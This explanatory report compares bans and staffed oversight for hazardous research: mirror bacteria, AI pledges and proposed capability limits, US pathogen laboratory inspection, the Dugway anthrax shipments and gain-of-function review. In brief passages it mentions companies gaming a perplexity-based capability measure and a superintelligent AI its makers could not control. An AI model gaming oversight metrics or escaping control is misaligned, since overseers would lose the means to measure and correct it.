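In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such an organism. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it either. If it could feed and grow outdoors, it might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

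Adamala had been working towards mirror cells but stopped. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away, so a ban now would sacrifice little. It did not object to making single mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But it would rule out mirror bacteria, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

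A single footnote in the US policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies cannot fund. No government has banned the work by law, and scientists disagree about whether one should, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the US rules. Outside federally funded research, the ban so far depends on scientists, funders and journals refusing to take part. It is also unsettled which steps towards a mirror cell the ban should cover. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs but also remove one of the main obstacles to making a whole mirror cell.

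### Calls and pledges on AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. They want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is about thirty words long and leaves open who would impose the ban, who would decide which projects fall under it, and who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

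A campaign statement can leave those questions open, but it can't bind anyone without answers to them. In March 2023, the same institute had published a letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so an outside tester would have little to measure a company against. The United States, China,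 Google and Meta did not sign. The pledge is weaker on verification than the White House pact of September 2026, in which companies agreed to hire outside auditors.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account contained a promise to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

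Such promises are very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but would need to see classified software and watch officers at work to learn whether a person makes a decision or merely approves what a machine recommends. Neither government is likely to allow that. The statements may still be useful because diplomats can refer back to them. In September 2026, the two countries announced that they would open a channel for AI incidents.

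The most specific proposal came from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI on November 30, 2026. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). As a yardstick they put forward perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text:

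perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. At one half, the perplexity is 2, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is attractive to an overseer because a tester with secret text could compute it quickly and the result is a number rather than an opinion. But laboratories also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and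 added that companies could easily game the measure. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

Even with a perfect measure, evaluators would have to test each company's strongest unreleased model, and someone would have to decide whether its safeguards were adequate, which is much of what an auditor does. The Altman and Brockman proposal would therefore still need staffed oversight, and mainly sets out when that oversight should happen.

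### The case for bans

Staffed oversight appeals to people who would rather not choose between safety and progress, but supporters of bans think it often lets those people avoid a choice they ought to make.

The practical argument for a ban is that a clear line is easier to police than a judgement of safety. To decide whether a laboratory may safely make a flu virus more transmissible, a reviewer has to estimate the chance of an escape, the number of people who might die and the value of the knowledge. The applicant usually knows more about all of these and has a career at stake. Under a ban, the reviewer only has to establish whether the applicant did the work. Technicians, journal editors and rival laboratories can also recognise a breach, so detection doesn't depend only on the few officials in charge. The U.S. Government defends its 2026 policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces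 several complex and subjective ones.

A firm limit is also harder to weaken gradually. A committee that approves one experiment has a precedent for approving a slightly riskier one, and each step can look reasonable. Competing laboratories find it easier to stop if they all have to stop at the same point, which is presumably why Altman and Brockman want a common limit and not just a promise from OpenAI.

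Some hazardous work may be impossible to do safely. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory working with a mirror bacterium has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it in any year. If fifty laboratories worked with it for twenty years, the chance of at least one release would be 63%. Inspectors who made each laboratory ten times safer would reduce that to about 10%. That would be a large improvement for most hazards, but the remaining risk would be far too high for an organism that nobody could contain again after a release. A similar argument applies to a superintelligent AI that its makers could not control, because people might have no way to correct the first failure.

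Supporters of bans also worry that oversight makes dangerous work respectable. A company with an auditor's report will find it easier to attract investors and customers and to fend off legislators, even if the auditor examined only what the company chose to show. Overseers also come to depend on the work they oversee, since an inspectorate with nothing to inspect would lose its budget. Supporters of bans often cite Asilomar as an example. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists reduced a broad public question to a technical question about containment, which they were best placed to answer themselves. The organisers did keep biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

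The Asilomar scientists are now judged fairly favorably because recombinant DNA turned out to be much less dangerous than they had feared and led to synthetic insulin. They didn't know this in 1975, and if the hazard had been real, moving from moratorium to permission in seven months would look reckless.

### Definition, displacement and detection

The argument for clear lines depends on whether they can be drawn clearly, and the US experience with gain-of-function research is not encouraging. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. According to 虎嗅网, one of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long called for tougher rules but thinks officials could apply this policy either too loosely or too strictly.

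The ban is hard to apply because it depends on predictions. An experiment counts as "potential" dangerous research if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. Reasonable experts will disagree about which outcomes are unlikely enough to exclude, and they must also predict whether the result could seriously harm society. The ban therefore requires much the same judgement as the reviews it was meant to simplify.

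A project can also become dangerous after everyone has agreed it is harmless. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, gives the example of a routine experiment in which scientists remove a gene from *E. coli* and then put it back to confirm what it does. Sometimes the bacterium grows too many hair-like filaments, a change associated with a greater ability to cause disease. A junior researcher may not realise that anything is wrong, and a ban applied to grant proposals would not catch it. Gillum runs research compliance at a university and wants a new national biosafety agency, so this is partly advocacy for the profession, but the example is a good one.

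Bans can move work instead of ending it. Gillum reports that by autumn 2025 some researchers had dropped promising projects or taken them abroad, while others were rewriting proposals in vague language to avoid review, but does not say how many did any of this. The vague proposals are the most worrying response, because the experiments remain and reviewers know less about them. Researchers can also switch to private funding, which the ban does not cover, or to purely computational research, which the policy generally permits even if its purpose is to design new biological agents. Critics in the profession would rather the government made the work safer. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting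 research that could prevent illness.

Displacement would matter even more for AI. The companies and countries that signed the Paris Call are presumably among the more cautious, and if they slowed down alone, some of their customers and researchers would move to those that did not sign. Supporters of a prohibition can fairly reply that this is a reason to make the ban global, though they would still need a way to achieve one.

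Finding breaches is another problem. Under the 2026 policy, the scientist applying for funding is the first to judge whether the research is dangerous, and must state that judgment in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency reviews it. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous. A scientist who makes a false statement therefore has at most a one in four chance of facing such an audit that year, and the auditors may miss the falsehood. The penalties are serious, including the loss of current federal funding and a ban of up to five years on further federal life sciences funding, but how well they deter depends on how many audits the body carries out, and the policy sets no minimum.

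Some activities are easier to detect than others. Training a frontier AI model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that a government could probably notice a very large training run. It would have more trouble noticing a company improving an existing model in a data centre shared with ordinary customers. Making a mirror bacterium would take years of unusual chemistry, which suppliers and colleagues might notice. Changing the host range of a virus is harder to detect, because a virologist can do it with equipment that thousands of laboratories own.

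The US ban on dangerous research has created a good deal of staffed oversight, because all of its checks require people. Institutions whose federally funded work could involve such research must set up a review panel of at least five qualified members and appoint an official contact. They must also train researchers every year and report relevant work they do with non-federal money. Agencies have to read the statements, and the central review body needs experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement.

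The strongest candidates for a ban are activities like making mirror bacteria, where the forbidden object is distinct, the possible harm is enormous and few people would lose anything today. Gain-of-function research is a poor candidate for a broad ban because the dangerous experiments are hard to separate from ordinary work on vaccines and drug resistance. Superintelligence could cause harm on the scale of mirror bacteria, but a ban on it would be as hard to define as one on gain-of-function research. Governments that want such a ban will have to hire inspectors and base the ban on something those inspectors can measure before the system exists.

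## Registering and inspecting laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten animals and crops. The rules apply to universities, companies and federal agencies, including the Army. Yet for more than a decade, an Army laboratory under the program's supervision sent out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

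### Registration

Suppose a university wants to study plague bacteria. Its application must name the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the experiments they plan. Inspectors then visit to check that the application is accurate, and the program issues a certificate that covers only what it lists. If the university later wants to add a room or change the work, it must apply for an amendment. Staff reviewed and approved 960 such amendments in 2024.

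A laboratory can wait years for its first certificate. The program approved no new laboratories in 2023 and seven in 2024, one of which had applied in 2019.

Everyone who will have access to the bacteria needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the person from access. Approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the program had to refuse, seven because they were in the country illegally and six because of serious criminal convictions.

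A records check cannot identify a scientist who has a grievance but a clean history. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army researcher who was authorized to handle the bacteria. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must therefore also assess whether their staff are suitable and keep watching for warning signs. Tier 1 includes the bacterium that causes plague, and about half of all registered laboratories hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

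The university must also appoint a responsible official, who has the authority to enforce the rules internally, inspects the laboratories every year and reports incidents to the government. The program can suspend a laboratory that has no one in this post.

The responsible official oversees three written plans:

- The biosafety plan sets out how staff will avoid infection. The Congressional Research Service describes four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below. Plague research usually takes place at level 3, where air must flow into the laboratory and not out of it.
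- The security plan covers locks, visitors and stock records. Tier 1 agents need three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm.
- The incident response plan covers events such as spills, fires, floods and break-ins. The university has to agree it with local emergency services.

Staff must test all three plans in exercises every year.

### Inspection

Inspectors read the plans and records, walk through the laboratories and check equipment such as safety cabinets. In 2024 there were 230 registered laboratories, and inspectors carried out 196 inspections. Of these, 141 were verification inspections, which focus on the parts of a laboratory where violations are most likely, and 24 were comprehensive reviews for renewing a registration, which usually happen every three years.

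A laboratory that knows inspectors are coming can tidy its records and postpone awkward work. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* reports that nearly half of inspections were unannounced in 2019, none in 2021 during the pandemic, and 62% in the first seven months of 2024.

The figures for 2021 to 2023 don't show whether inspectors find more when they visit unannounced. They made 34 serious findings in 2021 with no unannounced visits, 12 in 2022 with four, and 28 in 2023 with 81.

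The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send its report within 30 business days, or 10 if something needs urgent action. It reported that it issued 164 reports in 2025 and met the target for 88% of them. The government shutdown that autumn caused nearly all the late ones. Only two findings that year required immediate action.

A laboratory with systemic problems has 30 days after receiving the report to correct them, or it can agree to a corrective action plan with a longer timetable. One laboratory that entered a plan in 2020 was still on it in 2024.

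Between 2019 and 2023, inspectors recorded 3,447 departures from the rules. The examples in this table come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a guide to how inspectors grade departures.

| Subject | Findings, 2019–2023 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 1,511 | Staff don't follow the procedure for putting on and removing protective clothing |
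| Security | 453 | No one checks the full stock when a lead scientist leaves |
| Records | 443 | The inventory omits the strain or the date the laboratory acquired it |
| Training | 407 | Staff get no refresher course after a major change of plan |
| Incident response | 355 | The laboratory has not coordinated its plan with local responders |
| Responsible official | 121 | No one carries out the annual internal inspection |
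| Other | 157 | The registration contains inaccurate details |

Inspectors graded 75% of these findings as low severity, such as an out-of-date staff list, and about 5%, or 164, as serious, such as letting an unapproved person handle an agent. The biosafety total counts both defects in written plans and unsafe lab practice, so it doesn't show how often inspectors saw someone do something dangerous.

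### Suspension, revocation and fines

The program can issue an immediate action order to stop a single experiment, work in one room or the work of one scientist. A full suspension stops all work with select agents, although the laboratory may keep its stock locked away. If a laboratory is unwilling or unable to comply, the program can revoke its registration, and the laboratory must then give up its agents.

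Inspectors cannot impose fines, so they refer cases to the health department's inspector general or to investigators at the Department of Agriculture. The 2002 law set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and inflation adjustments have since raised these limits above $400,000 and $800,000. Knowingly holding a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone the law bars from access.

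The program rarely uses its strongest powers. In 2024 it suspended no laboratory, revoked no registration and referred one laboratory for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It notified the FBI of 14 matters, most of them lost samples. In 2023 it revoked one company's registration, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

Few sanctions might mean that laboratories behave well, as the program concludes, or that the sanctions are too blunt to use. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review from October 2015, described the enforcement options as limited and difficult to scale to what inspectors find. Closing a laboratory can interrupt vaccine research for months, while a letter requesting better records has very little effect on it. The review also recommended piloting a system for scoring the severity of findings.

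One of the largest penalties followed a case that inspectors did not discover. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people normally get from livestock, after cleaning a chamber used to infect animals. The university did not report the infection, and the government learned of it more than a year later, after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, asked for the university's records. CDC suspended the university's select agent work in 2007, and the university agreed to pay $1 million in 2008.

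### Losses, releases and exposures

The table below gives the thefts, losses and releases that laboratories reported in three years. The 2018 figures come from a letter to the US health secretary that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, published.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Releases | 193 | 215 | 273 |
| of which from registered laboratories | – | 87 | 83 |
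| of which from unregistered laboratories | – | 128 | 190 |

Most of these events were less serious than the word "release" suggests. The term covers anything that exposes a worker or gets past the main containment barrier, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet. The program agreed that 42 of the 273 releases in 2024 carried little or no risk of exposing anyone. None of them made anyone ill. The only person who fell ill in 2023 was a worker who caught tularaemia, another bacterial disease, after cutting themselves while examining an infected animal outdoors.

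Losses are also usually less alarming than they sound. In one of the nine cases in 2024, the laboratory later found the missing material. The other eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using up a vial without updating the inventory.

Most releases happen at hospital and diagnostic laboratories whose staff didn't know what they were handling. For example, a technician may grow bacteria from a feverish patient on an open bench and learn days later that they are a select agent. Everyone who was nearby may then need monitoring or antibiotics. In 2024, unregistered institutions provided such care to 876 people and registered ones to 69.

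Releases rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024, and all of the increase came from unregistered laboratories. The most likely explanation is that doctors sent them more infected samples. Reports of people infected with *Brucella melitensis*, which causes brucellosis, rose from 103 to 161, and identifications of the tularaemia bacterium rose from 116 to 214. Reported releases at registered laboratories, which inspectors visit, fell slightly to 83 in 2024, or about nine for every thousand people with approved access.

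These figures count reports rather than accidents, so a total can rise because more goes wrong, because laboratories do more work, or because staff become more willing to admit mistakes. Texas A&M would have been counted as having no infections before the Sunshine Project intervened. An overseer who treats every increase as a failure gives laboratories a reason not to report incidents. The severity of incidents and the rate per worker are more informative than the total.

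Changes to the list can also distort the trend. The government removed three *Brucella* species from it in January 2025, so reports of exposure will probably fall even if hospitals handle samples as before.

### The Dugway shipments

Dugway Proving Ground is an Army site in the Utah desert that tests defences against chemical and biological weapons. It supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax spores, which they used to develop detectors and diagnostic tests. Its staff exposed the spores to gamma radiation, tried to grow a small portion to confirm that nothing had survived, and shipped the rest as harmless.

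In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. The Defense Department traced shipments going back more than ten years. By July it had found that 86 laboratories in 20 states, Washington, DC, and seven other countries had received live spores. Its later count, which included laboratories that had received the material secondhand, was close to 200. About thirty people took antibiotics as a precaution, and no one is known to have fallen ill.

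Investigators tested the 33 batches that Dugway still had in stock and found live spores in 17.

The Defense Department's review found weaknesses both in how laboratories killed the spores and in how they checked that the spores were dead, but it did not identify a single cause. Military laboratories used different radiation doses and tests because there was no common standard. Dugway also tested too little of each batch and tested it too soon after irradiation. A spore damaged by radiation can take time to repair itself, so a dish that shows no growth may still contain living bacteria.

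The size of the test portion matters more than it might seem. If surviving spores are spread at random through a batch, then:

chance that the test misses them all = (1 − share of the batch tested)^(number of survivors)

For example, if ten spores survive in a batch and the laboratory tests 5% of it, the chance of missing them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the test missed them, the laboratory would have a clean result on file, and its staff could have followed the procedure exactly.

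Inspectors visited Dugway for years without discovering this. They could see that the laboratory had a procedure and kept records of using it. No outsider tested Dugway's claim that a batch was dead, yet once Dugway had made that claim, the select agent rules mostly stopped applying to the batch. The recipients did not need to register, and the shipments did not need the approval that live anthrax requires.

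A CDC laboratory in Atlanta made a similar mistake to Dugway's in June 2014, when it sent other CDC laboratories anthrax that it wrongly thought was dead. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. GAO later identified 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had not fully inactivated pathogens, about half of which the select agent program had not identified. The Scientist reported in 2017 that GAO also criticised the program's lack of independent oversight.

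The government tightened the rules in 2017. A laboratory that wants to treat a killed pathogen as exempt must now show by experiment that its method works, test the results, issue a certificate with each batch it sends out, and review the method every year. The responsible official must investigate any failure. Inspectors treat a departure from the validated method as serious. If the material has left the laboratory and may have exposed others, the program can suspend all the laboratory's work.

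### Paperwork and performance

The 2017 rules are better, but an inspector could check compliance with most of them by reading documents. The Maryland company exposed Dugway's failure by trying to grow the spores, and inspectors could have done the same. If they had picked three of Dugway's 33 remaining batches at random and tested them reliably, they would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one with live spores.

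Most of what inspectors look at can be checked in either way:

| What the laboratory claims | Checking the paperwork | Checking that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The spores are dead | Read the procedure and the radiation log | Have another laboratory try to grow samples from finished batches |
| The cabinet contains droplets | Read the maintenance certificate | Release smoke and see where the air carries it |
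| The stock is complete | Read the inventory | Pick entries at random and find the vials |
| Staff can handle a spill | Read the response plan | Stage a spill without warning and watch |

Performance checks take longer, need more skilled inspectors and sometimes disrupt research, so no inspectorate can do them for everything. Investigators also need records to find out where a dangerous batch has gone. Inspectors could sensibly check records everywhere and test performance where a hidden failure could affect people outside the laboratory. Killed pathogens clearly warrant performance tests, since the people who receive them usually handle them without protective equipment.

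### Inspection in Britain

Great Britain gives the job to its general workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). British rules sort biological agents into four hazard groups by the harm they can do to people. An employer must notify HSE before first working with an agent in any of the top three groups. If an agent isn't on the official list, the employer must assess it and assign it to a group, so a newly discovered virus falls under the rules from the start.

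Genetic modification has its own regulations, which grade the work as well as the organism. Lower-risk projects need notification at most, while projects in the two highest classes cannot begin until HSE consents. All these rules apply equally to universities, government institutes and private companies, whoever pays for the research.

HSE inspectors can issue notices on the spot. An improvement notice gives the employer a deadline, at least 21 days away, to put something right. A prohibition notice stops an activity at once if it risks serious injury. Ignoring either is a crime. Courts can impose unlimited fines and prison sentences of up to two years. But HSE cannot prosecute government departments, only censure them formally, even though government laboratories do some of the most dangerous work.

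HSE took over inspections of laboratories that handle animal pathogens after an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, in August 2007. The disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where a public research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil from old drains and left the site on the wheels of construction vehicles. The agriculture department had licensed and inspected the site, and the people running it had known for years that the drains needed work but had disagreed over who should pay.

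Britain had an accident similar to Dugway's but smaller. In 2014 *The Guardian* reported that a government veterinary laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to other British laboratories, one of more than a hundred accidents and near misses at British laboratories in about five years. There is no good evidence that British laboratories have fewer accidents than American ones, because the two countries count accidents differently. The clearer advantage of the British system is that fewer laboratories fall outside it.

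### What the list leaves out

The American list is clear, but it corresponds only loosely to how dangerous each pathogen is. The list in the program's report for 2024 omitted tuberculosis and MERS, which has killed about a third of diagnosed patients. It also omitted ordinary SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, although it included certain hybrids of that virus with the original SARS virus.

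The program also excludes weakened strains that it judges safe. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after infection with one of them, a plague strain that could not easily obtain the iron it needs to grow. He had an undiagnosed condition that causes iron to build up in the body, which probably made the strain deadly again. The program states that, since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. That record is impressive, but it omits Casadaban's death because the strain was exempt.

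Registration depends on laboratories knowing and declaring what they have. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus. The campus is not one of the two places in the world where an international agreement allows smallpox to be kept.

The select agent rules also cover private companies, which made up 17% of registered laboratories in 2024. But a company that takes no federal money and works only with unlisted viruses may be subject to little more than ordinary workplace law. In December 2022, a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse and discovered an unlicensed private laboratory. It held about a thousand mice and containers labelled as HIV, malaria and other pathogens. CDC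 found no evidence of select agents, but it relied on the labels and did not test the contents.

A longer list would not solve this, because each addition brings more laboratories under rules designed for anthrax. The number of registered laboratories has already fallen from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, though those that withdrew in the last two years said they no longer needed the agents. A lighter alternative would be to register every laboratory at biosafety levels 3 and 4, regardless of what it studies or who funds it, and inspect a sample of them. The United States has no complete register of these laboratories. The people behind the Reedley laboratory would presumably have ignored a registration requirement, but a register would let inspectors find the laboratories that try to obey the law.

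## Reviewing risky experiments before they start

Reviewers are needed as well as laboratory inspectors because a well-run laboratory can still propose an experiment that would be too dangerous in any building. Reviewers judge the experiment before it begins, when it is easiest to stop. This is difficult because they have to predict what an organism will do, mostly from documents that the applicant wrote.

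### One proposal and its reviewers

Suppose a university virologist asks NIH for money to study genetically engineered versions of a bird flu virus to learn why it sometimes infects farm animals. The virologist doesn't want to make the virus more dangerous, but it could adapt to mammals during the experiments.

Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, the virologist must first decide whether the project might lead to one of the seven listed outcomes. If it might, the virologist and a review panel at the university write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying.

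The institutional biosafety committee reviews the project separately. It must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the university, who represent the people living nearby. The committee decides what level of containment the work needs and checks the rooms, procedures and training. It can approve the project, require stricter precautions or refuse, and the virologist cannot start without its approval. The committee must judge whether the university can contain the virus, but it has no duty to consider whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

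At NIH, outside scientists score the proposal for merit, and staff check the virologist's statement about danger. If NIH is considering funding the project, it asks for a full risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiment so that it cannot produce a prohibited result, and making the lab more secure is not enough.

The file then goes to a single review body for the whole government, which makes a recommendation to NIH. If NIH funds the work, the university panel checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the virologist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

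| Reviewer | Information | Power to stop the project | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Knows the experiment best, but wants to do it | Can drop or change it | No set limit |
| University review panel | The proposal, and the virologist's answers | Reports its findings to NIH | No set limit |
| Biosafety committee | The procedures, rooms and staff | Can refuse approval | Usually several weeks |
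| NIH | The application and the scientific reviews | Can refuse money | Often seven to ten months |
| Central review body | The full risk assessment, and anything intelligence agencies share | Recommends; NIH decides | Target of 90 days, or 30 if urgent |

These reviews give less protection than their number suggests, because everyone after the virologist relies on the virologist's description. Five reviewers who each missed one dangerous project in five would together miss only about 1 in 3,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. Here, if the virologist honestly overlooks a danger, the central body may never see the project.

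### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 the health department gave the final review to a new central group of its own officials, under a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded disease surveillance and vaccine development.

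A project could receive money only if it met eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen could plausibly be the source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No safer method would answer the question equally well.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
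6. They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to keep overseeing the work.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion favours more alarming pathogens, which may seem perverse. The reasoning was presumably that scientists should not create a dangerous virus unless nature might produce something like it anyway.

Few projects were reviewed against these criteria. In the framework's first five years, NIH's infectious disease institute referred three for review, according to U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long criticised this research. The health department approved two of them in 2018, both on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. It did not announce the decisions, and the public learned of them from *Science* in February 2019.

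Funding agencies had to refer a project if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. GAO reported in January 2023 that the health department had no standard for what those words meant, and recommended that it write one. The recommendation was still open in March 2025.

By then OSTP, the White House science office, had defined a reasonably anticipated outcome as one that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. The definition came in a May 2024 policy meant to replace the 2017 framework and two older policies on research that others could misuse. The policy would also have required departmental review at every federal agency that funded such work.

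President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy the day before it was due to take effect, and NIH withdrew its instructions for applying that policy. The July 2026 replacement still uses almost the same definition of likelihood, so the vagueness some scientists see in it did not begin with the current administration.

The larger change is in what the final reviewers may approve. Under the 2017 framework, they could let scientists create a potential pandemic pathogen if the benefits were great enough. The central body's task is instead to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. But a footnote in the policy directs reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm to society, so benefits may still affect whether a project meets that definition.

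### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| NIH rules on engineered genetic material | In force; biosafety committees apply them |
| NIH's draft biosafety policy | Not in force; comments closed on October 19, and it would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version |
| 2012 and 2014 policies on research that others could misuse, 2017 framework and 2024 policy | Replaced by the July 2026 policy |
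| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | In force, but the review system is still being set up |
| Select agent regulations | Unchanged |

Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their review panels, so the virologist in the example would have trouble getting a decision this month.

### Signs that review is failing

Three referrals in five years could mean that dangerous projects are rare, or that officials failed to recognise most of them. U.S. Right to Know quotes Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs GAO's public health work, as saying that without a consistent definition "we don't have assurance that they're seeing all of them".

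An auditor could test this by reading a random sample of the projects that officials did not refer. If the auditor read 300 and found them all harmless, we could be 95% confident that officials should have referred fewer than 1 in 100 of the projects they held back. The central body could use its power to audit scientists' statements for this test, if it chose the statements at random.

Inconsistent decisions are another sign of an unclear definition. GAO concluded that the 2017 wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2025, NIH leaders overruled staff who had removed projects from the list for suspension. That dispute was partly about who should decide, but it also suggests that the definition left much unclear. A simple test would be to have several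 reviewers independently assess the same twenty proposals. If they disagree about half of them, the outcome depends on who reviews the proposal.

The paperwork for US-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, for example, did not get enough attention. In 2016 an NIH committee considered a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance, the New York nonprofit that passed the money on to the institute. The members discussed whether the coronavirus experiments needed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let them proceed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH did require the scientists to stop and tell it if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

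A modified virus later reached levels far above that limit in mice. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in its April 2018 progress report. If so, NIH had the result for three years without acting on it. The next report was almost two years late, and the health department's inspector general criticised NIH for not following up. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. Even so, a grant condition offers little protection unless someone is responsible for reading the results.

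Secrecy makes all three problems harder to find. GAO said in 2023 that little was known about who sat on the departmental review group, so outsiders could not tell whether it had the right expertise (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). In *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO recommended that the department publish key information about its risk reviews, including the steps it takes to reduce risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. The July 2026 policy requires the central body to name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. This would address much of GAO's criticism if the reports include the reasons for the recommendations as well as totals.

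### Biosafety committees and their minutes

The evidence on biosafety committees is limited and old. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, the watchdog group that later exposed the infection at Texas A&M, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and some had not been meeting. The group was a critic of biodefence research, but its views do not explain why some committees had no minutes to send.

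Committees must post the minutes of every meeting held since June 1, 2025, on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page. A researcher could use these minutes to count how many projects a committee handles per meeting and how often it demands changes or refuses approval. For example, a committee that approved forty projects in an hour would have spent an average of ninety seconds on each, although some members may have read them beforehand. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though it would cost little to fund.

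Workload matters because universities keep receiving new duties without money to carry them out. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, Issues in Science and Technology's collection of responses to Gillum's article, a former adviser to a congressional commission on biotechnology calls biosafety an "unfunded mandate" that results in "limited oversight of much research and substantial oversight of limited research".

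NIH set out to modernise biosafety in September 2025 and received more than two hundred comments before it published its draft policy in August 2026. The draft would extend oversight from engineered genetic material to all biohazards. This would close a gap, since a virus can become more dangerous without anyone editing its genes.

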